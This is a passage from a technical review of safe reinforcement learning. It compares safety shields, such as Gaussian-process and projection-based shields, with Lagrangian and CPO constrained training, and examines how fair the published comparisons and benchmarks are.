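Suppose the model predicts that a robot will stop 10 cm from a wall. If the standard deviation is 2 cm, the ellipsoid extends 7.6 cm towards the wall, and the shield accepts the action. If the standard deviation is 3 cm, the ellipsoid extends 11.5 cm, and the shield rejects the same action. More data near the wall could later reduce the standard deviation enough for the shield to accept the action.

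The system starts inside the invariant set, where the backup controller can keep it safe. The shield accepts an action only after checking that the backup controller can probably return the system to that set afterwards. If the next proposed action fails this check, the shield can use the backup plan it checked one step earlier. RECREG uses the same idea with a learned backup policy.

#### Assumptions about the backup controller and the model

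The designer has to supply the backup controller and its invariant set. The controller is a linear rule that pushes the system back towards a resting point, and it must keep the system inside the invariant set despite disturbances and sensor noise. In the obstacle tasks, it just brakes. Goodall and Belardinelli computed the more complex controllers from the environments' dynamics, while the Gaussian process has to learn those dynamics from data.

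The proof also requires the Gaussian process's error bars to be reliable and its predicted states to be approximately normally distributed. To check normality, Goodall and Belardinelli drew 5,000 samples at each predicted step. The cartpole samples passed the test for most of the published steps, but those from the obstacle tasks failed at every step from 12 to 20. The deviations were small, and a test with so many samples detects even slight ones. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest that their approximate sampling method may also be partly responsible.

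They tolerate a risk of 0.01% per step, which adds up to a guaranteed safety probability of 98% over 200 steps and 90% over 1,000 steps. They give the risk as 0.001% in some places, but most of their published guarantees match 0.01%.

The width of 3.82 standard deviations comes from the normal distribution of a single variable. Cartpole has four state variables, and an ellipsoid of this width contains only about 99.4% of a four-dimensional normal distribution. If the ellipsoid touches one flat limit, such as a maximum angle, the risk of crossing that limit is still about 0.007%. But the risks at several limits and over 20 predicted steps can add up, so the risk per step may be higher than 0.01%.

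Sampling would be far slower than the ellipsoid calculation at this level of safety. Confirming a risk of at most 0.01% with 99% confidence takes about 46,000 sampled futures without a violation. On cartpole, with a 20-step horizon, the ellipsoid calculation took 1.7 seconds, while sampling just 5,000 futures took 36 seconds.

#### Violations and returns

Goodall and Belardinelli trained five agents per method on ten tasks:

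- cartpole, in which a cart has to balance a pole, and a second version that rewards the cart for reaching a target speed;
- a mountain car that must not hit a wall on the far side of the valley;
- four tasks in which a point moves to a goal past one or more obstacles or boundaries;
- two road tasks with a speed limit;
- Hopper, which has to stay upright and earns extra reward for moving forward.

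Goodall and Belardinelli compared the agents with CPO, Lagrangian PPO and two earlier shields, model predictive shielding (MPS) and its extension, dynamic MPS. Both earlier shields use the true equations of motion and can't handle randomness, so they tested these shields without disturbances or sensor noise.

The table shows the return at the end of training, with the probability of satisfying the safety rule in brackets for the two constrained methods. That probability was 100% for every shield on every task.

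| Task | Gaussian-process shield | Dynamic MPS | CPO | Lagrangian PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 200.0 | 200.0 | 200.0 (100%) | 188.0 (91%) |
| Cartpole, target speed | 30.7 | 65.1 | 152.0 (98%) | 171.0 (81%) |
| Mountain car | 91.3 | 81.2 | −30.4 (99.5%) | 73.2 (88%) |
| Obstacle 1 | 32.2 | 32.7 | 32.5 (100%) | 32.9 (100%) |
| Obstacle 2 | 22.9 | 20.2 | 15.3 (94%) | 34.2 (0%) |
| Obstacle 3 | 4.7 | 4.3 | 8.6 (90%) | 33.4 (15%) |
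| Obstacle 4 | 15.5 | 11.3 | 8.6 (92%) | 33.4 (0%) |
| Road | 23.0 | 22.8 | 22.9 (97%) | 22.9 (0%) |
| Road in two dimensions | 23.9 | 24.0 | 24.0 (97%) | 24.1 (7%) |
| Hopper | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,005 (98%) | 624 (0%) |

The Gaussian-process shield was as safe as shields given the true equations, and its return was usually similar to or higher than that of dynamic MPS. Several of its leads in return were small compared with the variation between runs. In the third obstacle task, for example, both shields' returns had standard errors of about 6.

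Reaching the goal in the obstacle tasks is worth 30 points, so the shielded agent's return of 4.7 in the third obstacle task means that it usually failed to reach the goal. Lagrangian PPO reached the goal reliably in that task but nearly always broke the rule. In the second obstacle task, the obstacle lies on the straight line between the start and the goal, and Lagrangian PPO never completed an episode safely.

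The shield lost the most return in the second cartpole task, where CPO earned five times as much. CPO satisfied the rule there with 98% probability, the level that the shield's theorem guarantees. The shield did better than its guarantee in the tests, but a designer who needs only 98% would get much less return from the shield than from CPO.

These safety figures describe the end of training. Goodall and Belardinelli report violations early in training, when the error bars were not yet reliable, but they give no totals. The table therefore doesn't show whether the shielded agent had fewer violations overall than CPO or Lagrangian PPO. It probably had less time to commit them on some tasks, such as cartpole, where it reached the best possible return more than ten times faster than either method.

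The agent learns quickly partly because it trains on simulated futures from the Gaussian process, as well as using the process for safety. A simulated future ends if it breaks the rule, and the agent earns no further reward from it. This gives the agent less reason to compete with the shield for control, the way the AMBS agents seemed to in Safety Gym. At the end of training, the agent's policy was still unsafe without the shield.

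#### Hopper and the limits of the backup controller

On Hopper, the shield overrode the agent at every step. The robot receives 1 point for each step it stays upright, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the return of 1,000 came entirely from the backup controller holding it in place. This result shows that the backup controller works, but not how well the agent learned.

The cause was a very small invariant set. The backup controller could stabilize the robot only near its resting position, so the shield classified almost every other state as unrecoverable. Better predictions from the Gaussian process would not have changed this. Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that complex robots may need richer or learned backup controllers.

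They also checked this invariant set by simulation rather than proof, using 256 runs for each candidate size. Even with no failures in 256 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as 1.2% at 95% confidence, more than 100 times the tolerated risk per step.

The method becomes slow with more than about 20 state variables. It can handle moving obstacles if their motion is known, but learning how they move remains an open problem.

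### Replacing, projecting or masking unsafe actions

After a shield has identified the safe actions, it needs a rule for choosing one. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues compared three rules. Suppose the safe range for a motor's force is −2 to 3, and the agent proposes 5.

- Replacement discards the proposal and uses another safe action, either a random one or the choice of a backup controller.
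- Projection picks the closest safe action, which here is 3.
- Masking, a form of pre-shielding, limits the agent's choice to the range −2 to 3.

To isolate the effect of these rules, Krasowski and colleagues gave every shield the same correct model and the same invariant set. The tasks were to balance an inverted pendulum and to hold a quadrotor steady in a vertical plane despite random disturbances of limited size. They tested five learning algorithms with ten seeds each.

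None of the shielded agents broke the safety rule during training, while the unshielded agents kept breaking it even after their policies had converged. This is expected when the shield uses a correct model, so any violations behind a similar shield with a learned model would come from errors in the model or the safe region.

On the quadrotor, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned the most reward on average. The shield also intervened much less often with replacement than with projection. Krasowski and colleagues report a low intervention rate for replacement compared with masking too, but those two rates aren't directly comparable. Masking has no individual interventions to count, so they measured the size of the permitted action range instead.

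Projection had two practical problems. Small numerical errors sometimes left the optimization problem without a solution, so projection still needed a backup controller. A projected action also tends to take the system to the edge of the safe region, where few safe actions remain, and after several unsafe proposals in a row the agent may have almost none left.

With a learned model, the edge of the safe region is also the most dangerous part of it, because an action there is safe only if the model's boundary is exact or cautious. A backup controller that steers back towards the middle leaves more room for error. Krasowski and colleagues did not test this, because their model was correct.

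Masking worked well for the pendulum, which has only one control input, but its results on the quadrotor were mixed. The quadrotor has two inputs, so the safe range of one can depend on the other, and the masking method for continuous actions handles only safe sets that are close to rectangular.

The experiments also compared ways for the agent to learn from corrected actions. Crediting the result to the agent's original proposal, with a fixed penalty for each intervention, worked best for both replacement and projection. These agents earned more reward than the average unshielded agent. Crediting the result to the shield's action instead helped with projection but made replacement worse. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that replacement often produces actions that the agent's own policy would rarely choose. This is a problem for algorithms such as PPO, which are designed to train on data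 from the current policy.

Both tasks reward the agent for staying near the centre of the safe region, so the results don't show which rule works best when the most rewarding actions lie near the region's edge or beyond it.

### How projection interferes with learning

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) explains why projection can slow learning. In the motor example, the shield changes proposals of 4, 5 and 9 to 3. The three proposals then have the same effect and earn the same reward, so the agent can't learn that 4 is closer to the safe range than 9. The paper calls this action aliasing.

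The damage depends on how the program treats the projection during training. It can treat the projection as part of the environment, so the agent only observes the outcome of its proposal, or it can build the projection into the policy and calculate how a change in the proposal would change the final action. In the second case, the calculated change is zero beyond the boundary, so the agent receives no signal to move its proposal back from 9 towards 3, even if the best action is 2.

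If the projection is part of the environment, the agent learns the value of each proposal from experience. A perfect value estimate would also be flat beyond 3. In practice, the estimate is imperfect and may slope there, which can by chance lead the agent back towards the safe range.

Markgraf and colleagues proved that the two versions have the same best achievable value under mild conditions. They then trained agents on four tasks: the pendulum, the quadrotor, a building's energy system and navigation past obstacles. They used TD3, which always picks the same action in a given state, and A2C, which picks actions at random from a learned distribution. Each result comes from seven training runs.

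With A2C, the two versions are mathematically equivalent and performed the same. With TD3, the version with the projection inside the policy did slightly better on the pendulum but clearly worse on the other three tasks, where several runs failed to converge.

#### Penalties that restore the learning signal

The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction:

h = w · ‖u − u_safe‖²

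Here u is the proposed action, u_safe is the projected action and w is a weight. With w = 1, the agent loses 1 point for proposing 4 and 36 points for proposing 9, so it again has a reason to move towards the safe range.

If the projection is part of the environment, the program subtracts this penalty from the reward, so the agent also learns to avoid states in which it will need large corrections later. If the projection is inside the policy, researchers have usually added the penalty to the policy's training objective. This penalty reflects only the current step and has no effect once the proposal reaches the boundary. Markgraf and colleagues therefore introduced a separate network that estimates future penalties, which can guide the policy further into the safe region.

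When the projection was part of the policy, both remedies improved TD3 on all four tasks. The new network worked better than the simpler penalty on the pendulum, the quadrotor and the energy system. The penalty worked better in navigation, where the shortest route runs close to the obstacles and the best action often lies on the boundary. On each task, at least one remedy matched or beat treating the projection as part of the environment with a penalty.

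These comparisons use the best of four penalty weights for each method, and finding that weight takes additional training runs. On the pendulum, large weights could severely reduce the return when the projection was part of the environment. With A2C, every remedy slightly reduced the return in navigation, because the penalty discouraged proposals near the obstacles, where the best route passes.

Building the projection into the policy also took 3 to 12 times as much computing time. The increase was smallest in navigation, where the program only has to check whether a single point lies in the safe set. In the other tasks, it has to check that a whole set of possible next states stays inside the invariant set. The increase was greatest for the quadrotor and the energy system.

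## How fair the comparisons with constrained optimization are

For each of the main comparisons, the table gives the shielded agent's violations and return as percentages of the constrained agent's, so violations below 100% favour the shield.

| Shield and tasks | Constrained agent | Violations | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMBS with PENL: PointGoal1, PointGoal2, CarGoal1 | Lagrangian DreamerV3 | 37%, 57%, 40% | 90%, 67%, 79% |
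| AMBS with PLPG: PointGoal1, ten million frames | Lagrangian DreamerV3 | 37% | 99% |
| AMBS: Assault, Double Dunk, Enduro, Kung-Fu Master, Seaquest | Lagrangian DreamerV3 | 75%, 18%, 76%, 2%, 62% | 224%, 100%, 100%, 121%, 7,503% |
| AMBS: Seaquest in 2026, surfacing rule and time limit | Lagrangian DreamerV3 | 43%, 105% | 333%, 428% |
| Latent shield: fixed grid, generated grids | CPO | 8%, 75% | – |
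| Latent shield: Cliff Driver, 10% and 50% sticking | CPO | 6%, 3% | 113%, 126% |
| Adaptive shield with penalty: Point robot in goal, button, push, circle | RCPO | 92%, 117%, 103%, 87% | 100%, 92%, 300%, 97% |
| Gaussian-process shield: ten control tasks | CPO | 0% | 20% to 180% |

For the five Atari games, "return" means the best score. CPO's return in the gridworld was negative, so a percentage would be meaningless. The last row counts test episodes with a violation. It includes only the tasks where CPO had violations, and it excludes the gridworld.

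Excluding the last row, the shielded agent had fewer violations in 16 of 19 comparisons, but the agents usually differed in more than the shield.

Training length is the easiest difference to correct for. He et al. trained CPO for longer than the agent with the latent shield. Per training step, the shielded agent's violations were 15% of CPO's in the fixed grid, 30% and 15% in Cliff Driver, and 150% in the generated grids. The correction therefore reverses only the result in the generated grids.

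### Cost limits and violation counts

A constrained agent has no incentive to bring its cost below the limit. If the limit is 25 per 1,000-step episode, an agent that trains for a million steps can commit 25,000 violations and still stay within it. For AMBS, Goodall and Belardinelli instead prefer the policy with the fewest violations, even if another gets more reward. They point out that this corresponds to a constrained problem with a cost limit of zero, or of the lowest cost the environment allows. They gave their Lagrangian agent in Safety Gym a limit of 1.

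The Atari limit is harder to interpret. Goodall and Belardinelli assigned a cost of 10 to each violation and set the limit on expected cost at about 9. If the expected cost includes all future violations, discounted by 0.997 per step, the limit allows about 27,000 violations in ten million steps, and the Lagrangian agent stayed below that only in Assault. If it counts only the first violation, as AMBS's safety critics do, the limit allows about 300,000, and the agent stayed below that in Assault, Enduro and Seaquest. Either way, the agent met its limit on average in Assault, although the table shows it losing to AMBS there.

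The choice of limit can change a comparison completely. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained 2,480 agents on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with OmniSafe, a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms. All of them used PPO with a Lagrangian penalty. In PointGoal1, the standard Lagrangian update gave these results:

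| Cost limit | Return | Cost per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 22.8 | 25.5 |
| 10 | 6.6 | 9.1 |

A shielded agent might have a return of 15 and a cost of 10 on the same task. Compared with the first row, it has 39% of the cost and 66% of the return, which looks like an ordinary trade-off. Compared with the second row, the same agent has 110% of the cost and 227% of the return, so it seems far better at the task and slightly less safe.

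Spoor and colleagues also trained agents with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 and plotted return against cost to see how much return is lost as cost falls. The curves have very different shapes. In the circle task, return falls steeply once the cost drops below about 20, but allowing a higher cost adds little return. In the button task, the slope is nearly constant. For Hopper with a speed limit, the curve is steep below a cost of 25, flatter up to about 300, and steep again above that.

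A single limit tests only one part of the curve. Spoor and colleagues recommend testing at least two limits per task, one where the curve is steep and one where it is flatter. For PointGoal1 they suggest 15 and 40. These curves come from PPO, and their preliminary SAC curves had different shapes, so the recommended limits may not suit an agent with a world model.

The comparisons also differ in which part of training they cover. Spoor and colleagues judge an agent by the last 5% of training, which in their experiments is 1.75 million steps, longer than most entire AMBS runs in Safety Gym. The AMBS comparisons include violations from the first step, which is right for a robot that learns in the real world but is a poor guide to the safety of an agent that trains in simulation and is deployed afterwards.

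### How much tuning a Lagrangian agent needs

*Lagrangian Methods*, a page of OmniSafe's documentation, warns that these algorithms are sensitive to their settings. The agent may earn little reward if the multiplier's starting value or learning rate is too high, and may violate the constraint if they are too low.

The Lagrange multiplier has no standard starting value. Spoor and colleagues start it at 1, the example code in SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods* starts it at 0.001, and the Atari agent that lost to AMBS started it at 0.000001. These numbers aren't directly comparable because rewards and costs have different scales in each program, which is also why settings transfer poorly from one task to another. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured how large a fixed multiplier could get before the agent lost a quarter of its return. Among the values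 tested, the limit was 1 in a small gridworld, 10 for the Car robot and 30 for the Point robot.

In the AMBS experiments on Safety Gym, the Lagrangian agent used SafeDreamer's default settings, with an initial multiplier of 0.01 and an initial step size of 0.000000005. Plain DreamerV3's violation rate in PointGoal1 implies a discounted cost about 20 above the limit. With that excess, the first update would raise the multiplier by 0.0000001. At that pace, the multiplier would need about ten million updates to reach 1, the weight that PENL has from the start. The step size grows during training, so the actual delay depends on another setting that controls this growth. Goodall and Belardinelli report no search over these settings, though they suggested after the Atari experiments that the Lagrangian agent might be more sensitive to tuning than AMBS.

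Better rules for updating the Lagrange multiplier might improve the constrained baselines. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) treats the update as a control problem. The ordinary update only accumulates past violations, while the PID version also responds to the current violation and to how quickly the cost is changing, which reduced oscillation and overshoot. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses another technique from control engineering and reports a shorter delay and fewer violations than earlier Lagrangian methods, at a competitive reward. In *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026), an augmented Lagrangian trained more stably than the standard one. The agent that AMBS was compared with already used an augmented Lagrangian,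 so the lack of one can't explain that agent's weak results.

Spoor and colleagues found no rule for updating the multiplier that was best in every case. They tested the ordinary update and a PID version at two limits on each of the eight tasks. With the ordinary update, the average cost exceeded the limit in four of the 16 cases, by at most 11%. With the PID version, it exceeded the limit in seven, and it reached 27.5 in PointGoal1 with a limit of 10. They tried only one PID configuration, which omits the term for the cost's rate of change and reacts slowly. If the cost stays 17 above the limit and the multiplier changes once per 20,000-step epoch, the multiplier rises by only about 3 over the entire run. The large overshoot may therefore come from the settings rather than the PID method.

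Better tuning, however, might not have let every Lagrangian agent in the table match the shield. In *Saute RL* (2022), a PID Lagrangian agent did only about as well as an ordinary Lagrangian agent, even after considerable effort to tune it.

### The choice of constrained agent

Three of the rows compare a shield with CPO, which may be a weak baseline for safety. *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark covering several families of safe learning algorithms, ranked Lagrangian methods safest overall and CPO-based methods second. CPO-based methods kept more of the reward but were less safe, particularly with complex robots. This fits what Ray and colleagues had found in Safety Gym.

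Lagrangian agents can get close to zero cost. *Safety-Gymnasium* tested one on eight tasks in which several agents jointly control a robot with a speed limit. Its cost was below 1 per episode on six of them, where the same algorithm without a constraint had costs between 565 and 981. However, it kept only 28% to 60% of the unconstrained return on those six tasks.

*Saute RL* did better on a goal task with the Car robot. Its method adds the remaining cost budget to the agent's observations, so the agent can tell when it has used up its allowed violations. During training, its mean cost was 0.22 per episode, compared with 13.7 for the PID Lagrangian agent, and its return was 2.81 compared with 2.91. By the opening table's measures, that is 2% of the violations and 97% of the return, which is as good as the best results for shields, even though the method uses neither a shield nor a learned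 model. A shield's large advantage over one constrained agent is therefore weak evidence that shields outperform constrained training in general.

The underlying learning algorithm may matter even more than the safety method. Late in its ten-million-frame run on PointGoal1, DreamerV3, which learns a world model, had about 2.4 violations per 1,000 steps and a return of 19.7 when trained with a Lagrangian penalty. Spoor and colleagues' PPO agents, also trained with a Lagrangian penalty and with a limit of 10, had 9.1 violations per 1,000 steps and a return of 6.6. The gap is only a rough indication because the two suites differ in their robots and observations. Still, when researchers compare a shield on a world-model agent with CPO, much of the difference they measure could come from the world model.

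Kwon and colleagues avoid this problem because they added their penalty and shield to the same RCPO agent that they used as the baseline, with the same cost limit of zero. Their comparison also has the smallest differences, with the shielded agent having between 87% and 117% as many violations as the baseline. Their shield looks only one or two steps ahead, so a stronger shield might make more difference.

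### One run or several

Goodall and Belardinelli ran each Atari agent only once, so chance could account for some of the differences. In He and colleagues' two gridworld settings, the unshielded agents' total training violations had standard deviations of 31% and 36% of the mean. If the Atari totals vary by 30%, two agents that are equally safe on average will give a ratio of 76% or less, as in Assault, about one time in four when each is run once. They will give a ratio of 62% or less, as in Seaquest, about one time in eight. The results in Assault and Enduro are therefore compatible with no difference in safety. Chance can't plausibly explain the 2% in Kung-Fu Master or the 18% in Double Dunk.

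The Safety Gym experiments had five runs per agent, and their ratios are still imprecise. Combining the published confidence intervals gives these approximate ranges for AMBS with PENL:

| Task | Violations relative to the Lagrangian agent | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 37% | 23% to 60% |
| PointGoal2 | 57% | 48% to 68% |
| CarGoal1 | 40% | 32% to 49% |

All three ranges are well below 100%, so the reduction is real for these agents with these settings. More runs would narrow the ranges but couldn't correct for a badly chosen cost limit or multiplier.

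An average can be misleading even over ten runs. In Spoor and colleagues' HalfCheetah task, the PID agents had a mean cost of 16.8, below the limit of 25, but at least one of the ten runs must have exceeded the limit. The standard deviation across the runs was 28.3, and ten numbers between 0 and 25 can't vary that much. In the Ant task, agents with a fixed multiplier had a mean return of −2,602 with a standard deviation of 6,697, while the two methods that adjust the multiplier averaged about 3,300 each. Spoor and colleagues ask whether designers should train with a stricter limit than they need, so that an individual agent is more likely to comply.

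### What else the shielded agents received

Some shields use prior knowledge that the constrained agent lacks. The Gaussian-process shield had a backup controller and a region in which that controller keeps the system safe, while the CPO agent had neither. Oh and colleagues trained their filters' backup policy in a simulator beforehand and did not count the crashes that occurred during this training. Galesloot and colleagues gave their shields the set of possible transitions, but they compared them with other offline methods, not with constrained agents.

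*Safe Policy Optimization with Local Generalized Linear Function Approximations* (2021), which does not use shielding, compares its agent with CPO and two Lagrangian agents on a Safety Gym task. Only its agent made no unsafe moves. That agent could plan its route on a map divided into 50 × 50 cells, with features built from the distances to the goal and the hazards. An agent that has to learn by trial and error what a hazard is will make mistakes that such a planner can avoid.

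It is reasonable for a shield to use a simulator or a backup controller if one will be available in practice, but the constrained agent should then have it too. The agent could practise in the same simulator and make its mistakes there, or start by imitating the backup controller. It could do neither in any of the comparisons in the table.

The constrained agents sometimes have the advantage instead. Kwon and colleagues gave the constrained agents in their comparison the true physical parameters, which the shielded agent had to infer. CPO had extra training time in the experiments by He and colleagues. AMBS and its Lagrangian counterpart are the most evenly matched pair in this respect, since both learned from the same labels and started without a backup controller.

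The shielded agents and the constrained optimization baselines were trained with different penalties. AMBS in Safety Gym, the latent shield and the adaptive shield all train the agent to avoid unsafe actions as well as overriding them. There is good reason to do this, since Krasowski and colleagues found that penalizing each intervention improves training even when the shield's model is correct. But the comparison is then between a shield with one penalty and a baseline with another. Only Kwon and colleagues published results for their penalty without the shield, and in those experiments adding the shield made little consistent difference.

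### The case for each side

The best argument for shields is that they don't depend on what the agent has learned. Goodall and Belardinelli write that a constrained agent's safety depends on its policy, while a shielded agent's depends on the shield. If the model is good from the start, the shield prevents violations from the first step, as Krasowski and colleagues' shields did.

A shield that learns its model along with the policy loses much of this advantage. In Safety Gym, AMBS with PLPG had most of its violations early in training. It still had 44% fewer violations than the Lagrangian agent in the first million frames, though perhaps partly because its penalty was heavier.

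Constrained training needs no model of the environment. Krasowski and colleagues call this its main advantage and see great potential for it where unsafe actions do no major damage. Their own shields need a model that covers everything the real system might do. Constrained training is also easy to add to PPO or SAC, with relatively small code changes according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*. This is one reason researchers have tested it much more widely than shields. The SafePO library's developers ran its algorithms in 54 environments, while the AMBS comparison in Safety Gym covers three.

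The choice also depends on how serious a violation would be. A constrained agent may be enough if a low rate of violations is tolerable, but if even one is unacceptable, it is worth paying for a simulator or for an engineer to build a reliable model.

### A fairer experiment

A fair test would use one learning agent throughout, such as DreamerV3, and change the shield and the penalty separately.

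| | No penalty | Fixed penalty | Lagrangian penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | Plain agent | Penalty alone | Constrained agent |
| Shield | Shield alone | AMBS with PENL | Shield on a constrained agent |

Goodall and Belardinelli ran four of these six agents in Safety Gym. They did not run the agent with a fixed penalty and no shield, or the Lagrangian agent with a shield. A shielded Lagrangian agent would show whether shielding and constrained training work better together. The comparison should also include Huang et al.'s SafeDreamer as a seventh agent, because it also uses its world model to avoid danger before acting.

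Researchers could run each agent at several levels of strictness, such as cost limits of 0, 15 and 40 in PointGoal1 for the Lagrangian agents and three risk thresholds for the shields. They could then plot return against violations for each method. If the shielded curve is higher at every violation count, the shield is better on that task. If the curves cross, the better method depends on how many violations the designer can accept.

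In a fair comparison, all methods would get the same number of tuning runs, on tasks outside the test. They would train for equally long and start with the same data, simulator and backup controller, or with none of these. Researchers would count violations from the first real step, including any steps taken to collect data for the shield's model, and would report violations after training separately.

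If violation totals vary by about 30% between runs, ten runs per setting would usually be enough to detect a reduction of a third, but detecting a reduction of a quarter would take nearly 20. Testing the six agents in the grid on three tasks at three levels of strictness, with ten runs per setting, would take at most 540 runs. This is less than a quarter of the number Spoor and colleagues carried out, but each run would need more computation, because a world model has to train on a graphics processor and the shield samples hundreds of futures at every step.

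## What the benchmarks leave out

Even a fair comparison tests shields only against the dangers in the benchmark, and those are simple. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a safe reinforcement learning benchmark, uses five kinds of rule. The robot must not touch a hazard, exceed a speed limit, rise above a certain height, put a restricted limb on the ground or leave a permitted area. The simulator stores every position and speed, so it can check these rules at each step without error, which nobody can do outside a simulator.

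### Perfect safety labels

The shields in the Atari and Safety Gym experiments learned what is dangerous from an exact signal, the same one that the experimenters used to count violations. Studies of weaker signals usually derive them from the exact one. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) trains its method on labels that mark which of two recorded segments is safer, but generates these labels from the benchmark's cost function so that labelling mistakes don't obscure how well the algorithm works. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) also simulates its feedback with the true cost function, and acknowledges that feedback from people is often noisy.

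Small labelling errors matter because violations are uncommon. Suppose 1% of steps are unsafe, and a labeller catches 90% of them but also flags 2% of the safe steps. Out of 10,000 steps, that gives 90 correct alarms and 198 false ones, so more than two thirds of the flagged steps are safe. If a world model learned to reproduce these false alarms, about 45% of its 30-step futures would contain one even when every step was safe, and the shield would block almost every action.

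Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026) argue in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* that labelling every step is too expensive in practice. A human supervisor or safety monitor typically just stops the run at the first unsafe step. Their method trains a network to predict, from the beginning of a recorded run, whether it will end in a stop. If the predicted likelihood of a stop jumps after an action, that action receives a large share of the cost. A constrained agent then learns from these estimated costs.

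One study tested the new method with wrong labels on a simulated highway. One test moved the recorded stops by up to 15 steps in either direction, and another flipped the labels of 20% of the runs. Violation rates changed less with the new method than with the raw stop signals or a classifier, so an agent can tolerate some labelling errors. These agents had no shield, so the experiment doesn't show how much the same errors would weaken a learned shield.

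### Violations that do no lasting harm

When a robot violates a safety constraint in a benchmark, it drives on or the episode restarts. Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe if its cost per episode is below 25, so a robot can hit obstacles in every episode and still count as safe.

Learned shields depend on this leniency because they learn from violations. In PointGoal1, even the AMBS agent with the fewest violations had more than 9,000 in its first million steps. A shield for a real robot can need far fewer, but it still needs some. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built one for a robot arm that must handle an open bag of Skittles without spilling them. They trained its world model on 1,300 recorded runs, of which 1,000 were random movements, 150 were demonstrations without a spill, and 150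 were demonstrations with one. They labelled the spills by hand.

Nakamura and colleagues write that their filter can protect only against outcomes that the world model can predict, so the model has to train on some unsafe data. Spilled sweets are easy to sweep up, but nobody could collect 150 examples of a robot injuring a person. The researchers did avoid spills when collecting demonstrations to train a careless policy on which to test the filter. They sealed the bag from the inside so that the demonstrators could lift it by the wrong end without losing any sweets.

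Counting violations also doesn't show how bad each one is. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) therefore proposes measuring the longest unbroken series of unsafe steps in an episode. If one robot clips the edge of a hazard 20 separate times, for one step each, and another drives through the middle for 20 steps in a row, both have a cost of 20, but their longest series are 1 and 20 steps.

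In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, one agent exceeded its cost budget in 18% of episodes on a task with a four-legged robot, and another did so in 36%. The average excess across all episodes was about 2.2 for both agents, because the first agent's overruns were twice as large.

Some newer methods take severity into account. *FAITH* (2026) presents a humanoid robot filter that tries to minimize the predicted peak harm when it finds no safe action. *Failing Gracefully* (2026) estimates what damage, such as a spilled drink or a broken glass, would result if a joint suddenly failed in a given position, so the robot can prefer movements in which a failure would do less damage. A benchmark that adds 1 for every violation can't show whether either method makes violations less severe.

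### Rare disasters

Benchmark designers make hazards common so that differences between agents show up within a few runs. This makes the results nearly useless for estimating rare failures.

Suppose a finished policy has the same small probability p of a violation at every step, and the steps are independent. The probability of completing n steps without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a risk of one in a million or more with 95% confidence, the test must be long enough that a policy with exactly that risk would pass it at most 5% of the time:

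(1 − 0.000001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.000001) ≈ 2,996,000

The policy therefore needs to run for about three million steps without a violation. If one violation occurs, the test needs about 4.7 million steps in total.

Published tests are much shorter. Tetteh and Fleming's evaluation of 100 episodes, with up to 1,000 steps each, covers at most 100,000 steps. Even with no violations, it would show only that the risk per step is below three in 100,000. Training runs are longer, but the policy and the shield keep changing, so their steps don't all carry the same risk. Steps within an episode also aren't independent. A robot parked in an empty corner can add thousands of safe steps that provide no evidence about how it behaves near a hazard.

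A failure risk of one in a million per step would also be a poor safety record for many machines. The robot arm with the Skittles makes 15 decisions per second, so at that risk it would fail about once every 18.5 hours of operation. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails on average less than once in a given period, engineers have to run it for three such periods without a failure. For one failure in ten years, that means 30 years of operation, or one year with 30 identical robots.

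Rare violations are a problem for training as well as testing. If a violation happens on average once in a million steps, an agent that trains for a million steps has a 37% chance of never experiencing one. A shield that learns what is dangerous only from labels would then have no examples of a violation.

A simulator can shorten the test if the designers know what causes the failure. For example, a drone might crash only in strong gusts, which come once in 10,000 steps. If it survives 300 simulated gusts, the crash risk is below 1% per gust with 95% confidence, and therefore below one in a million per step. The 300 gusts replace three million ordinary steps. But this works only if gusts are that rare and nothing else makes the drone crash, and the designers can't confirm either condition from the simulator.

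### Dynamics that stay the same

Layouts vary between episodes in Safety Gym and in the procedurally generated visual gridworld, but the robot moves the same way during training and testing. Guarantees often rely on this. For example, the guarantee that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues proved applies to the environment the samples came from. Very small changes can matter to an agent trained in just one layout. Jin and colleagues regard freeing a single grid cell as a major shift.

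*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) measures what happens when the dynamics change. In the simulator, an agent recommends insulin doses and meals for people with diabetes, whose responses to insulin vary. The researchers trained eight constrained algorithms, each on a single patient per group, and tested the policies on new patients. The main measure was time in range, the share of time that blood glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

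Seven of the eight algorithms lost between 8 and 13 percentage points on the new patients. CPO, for instance, fell from 87% to 77%. The eighth, PCPO, had never learned the task and stayed below 40%. Meeting a constraint during training therefore did not guarantee meeting it with another patient.

They then added a shield to the finished policies. Its learned model uses recent measurements to adapt to each patient and forecasts glucose up to two hours ahead. The shield pairs the policy's most probable doses with each possible meal, and lowers the probability of any pair for which the glucose forecast goes too low or too high. Its lower limit is 80 mg/dL, above the clinical limit of 70, to allow for forecast errors. Below 60, a fixed rule that doesn't use the model blocks insulin and recommends carbohydrates.

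The table shows the change in time in range, in percentage points, when the shield is on.

| Patients | Average change over eight algorithms | Smallest and largest change | Algorithms with larger glucose swings |
|---|---|---|---|
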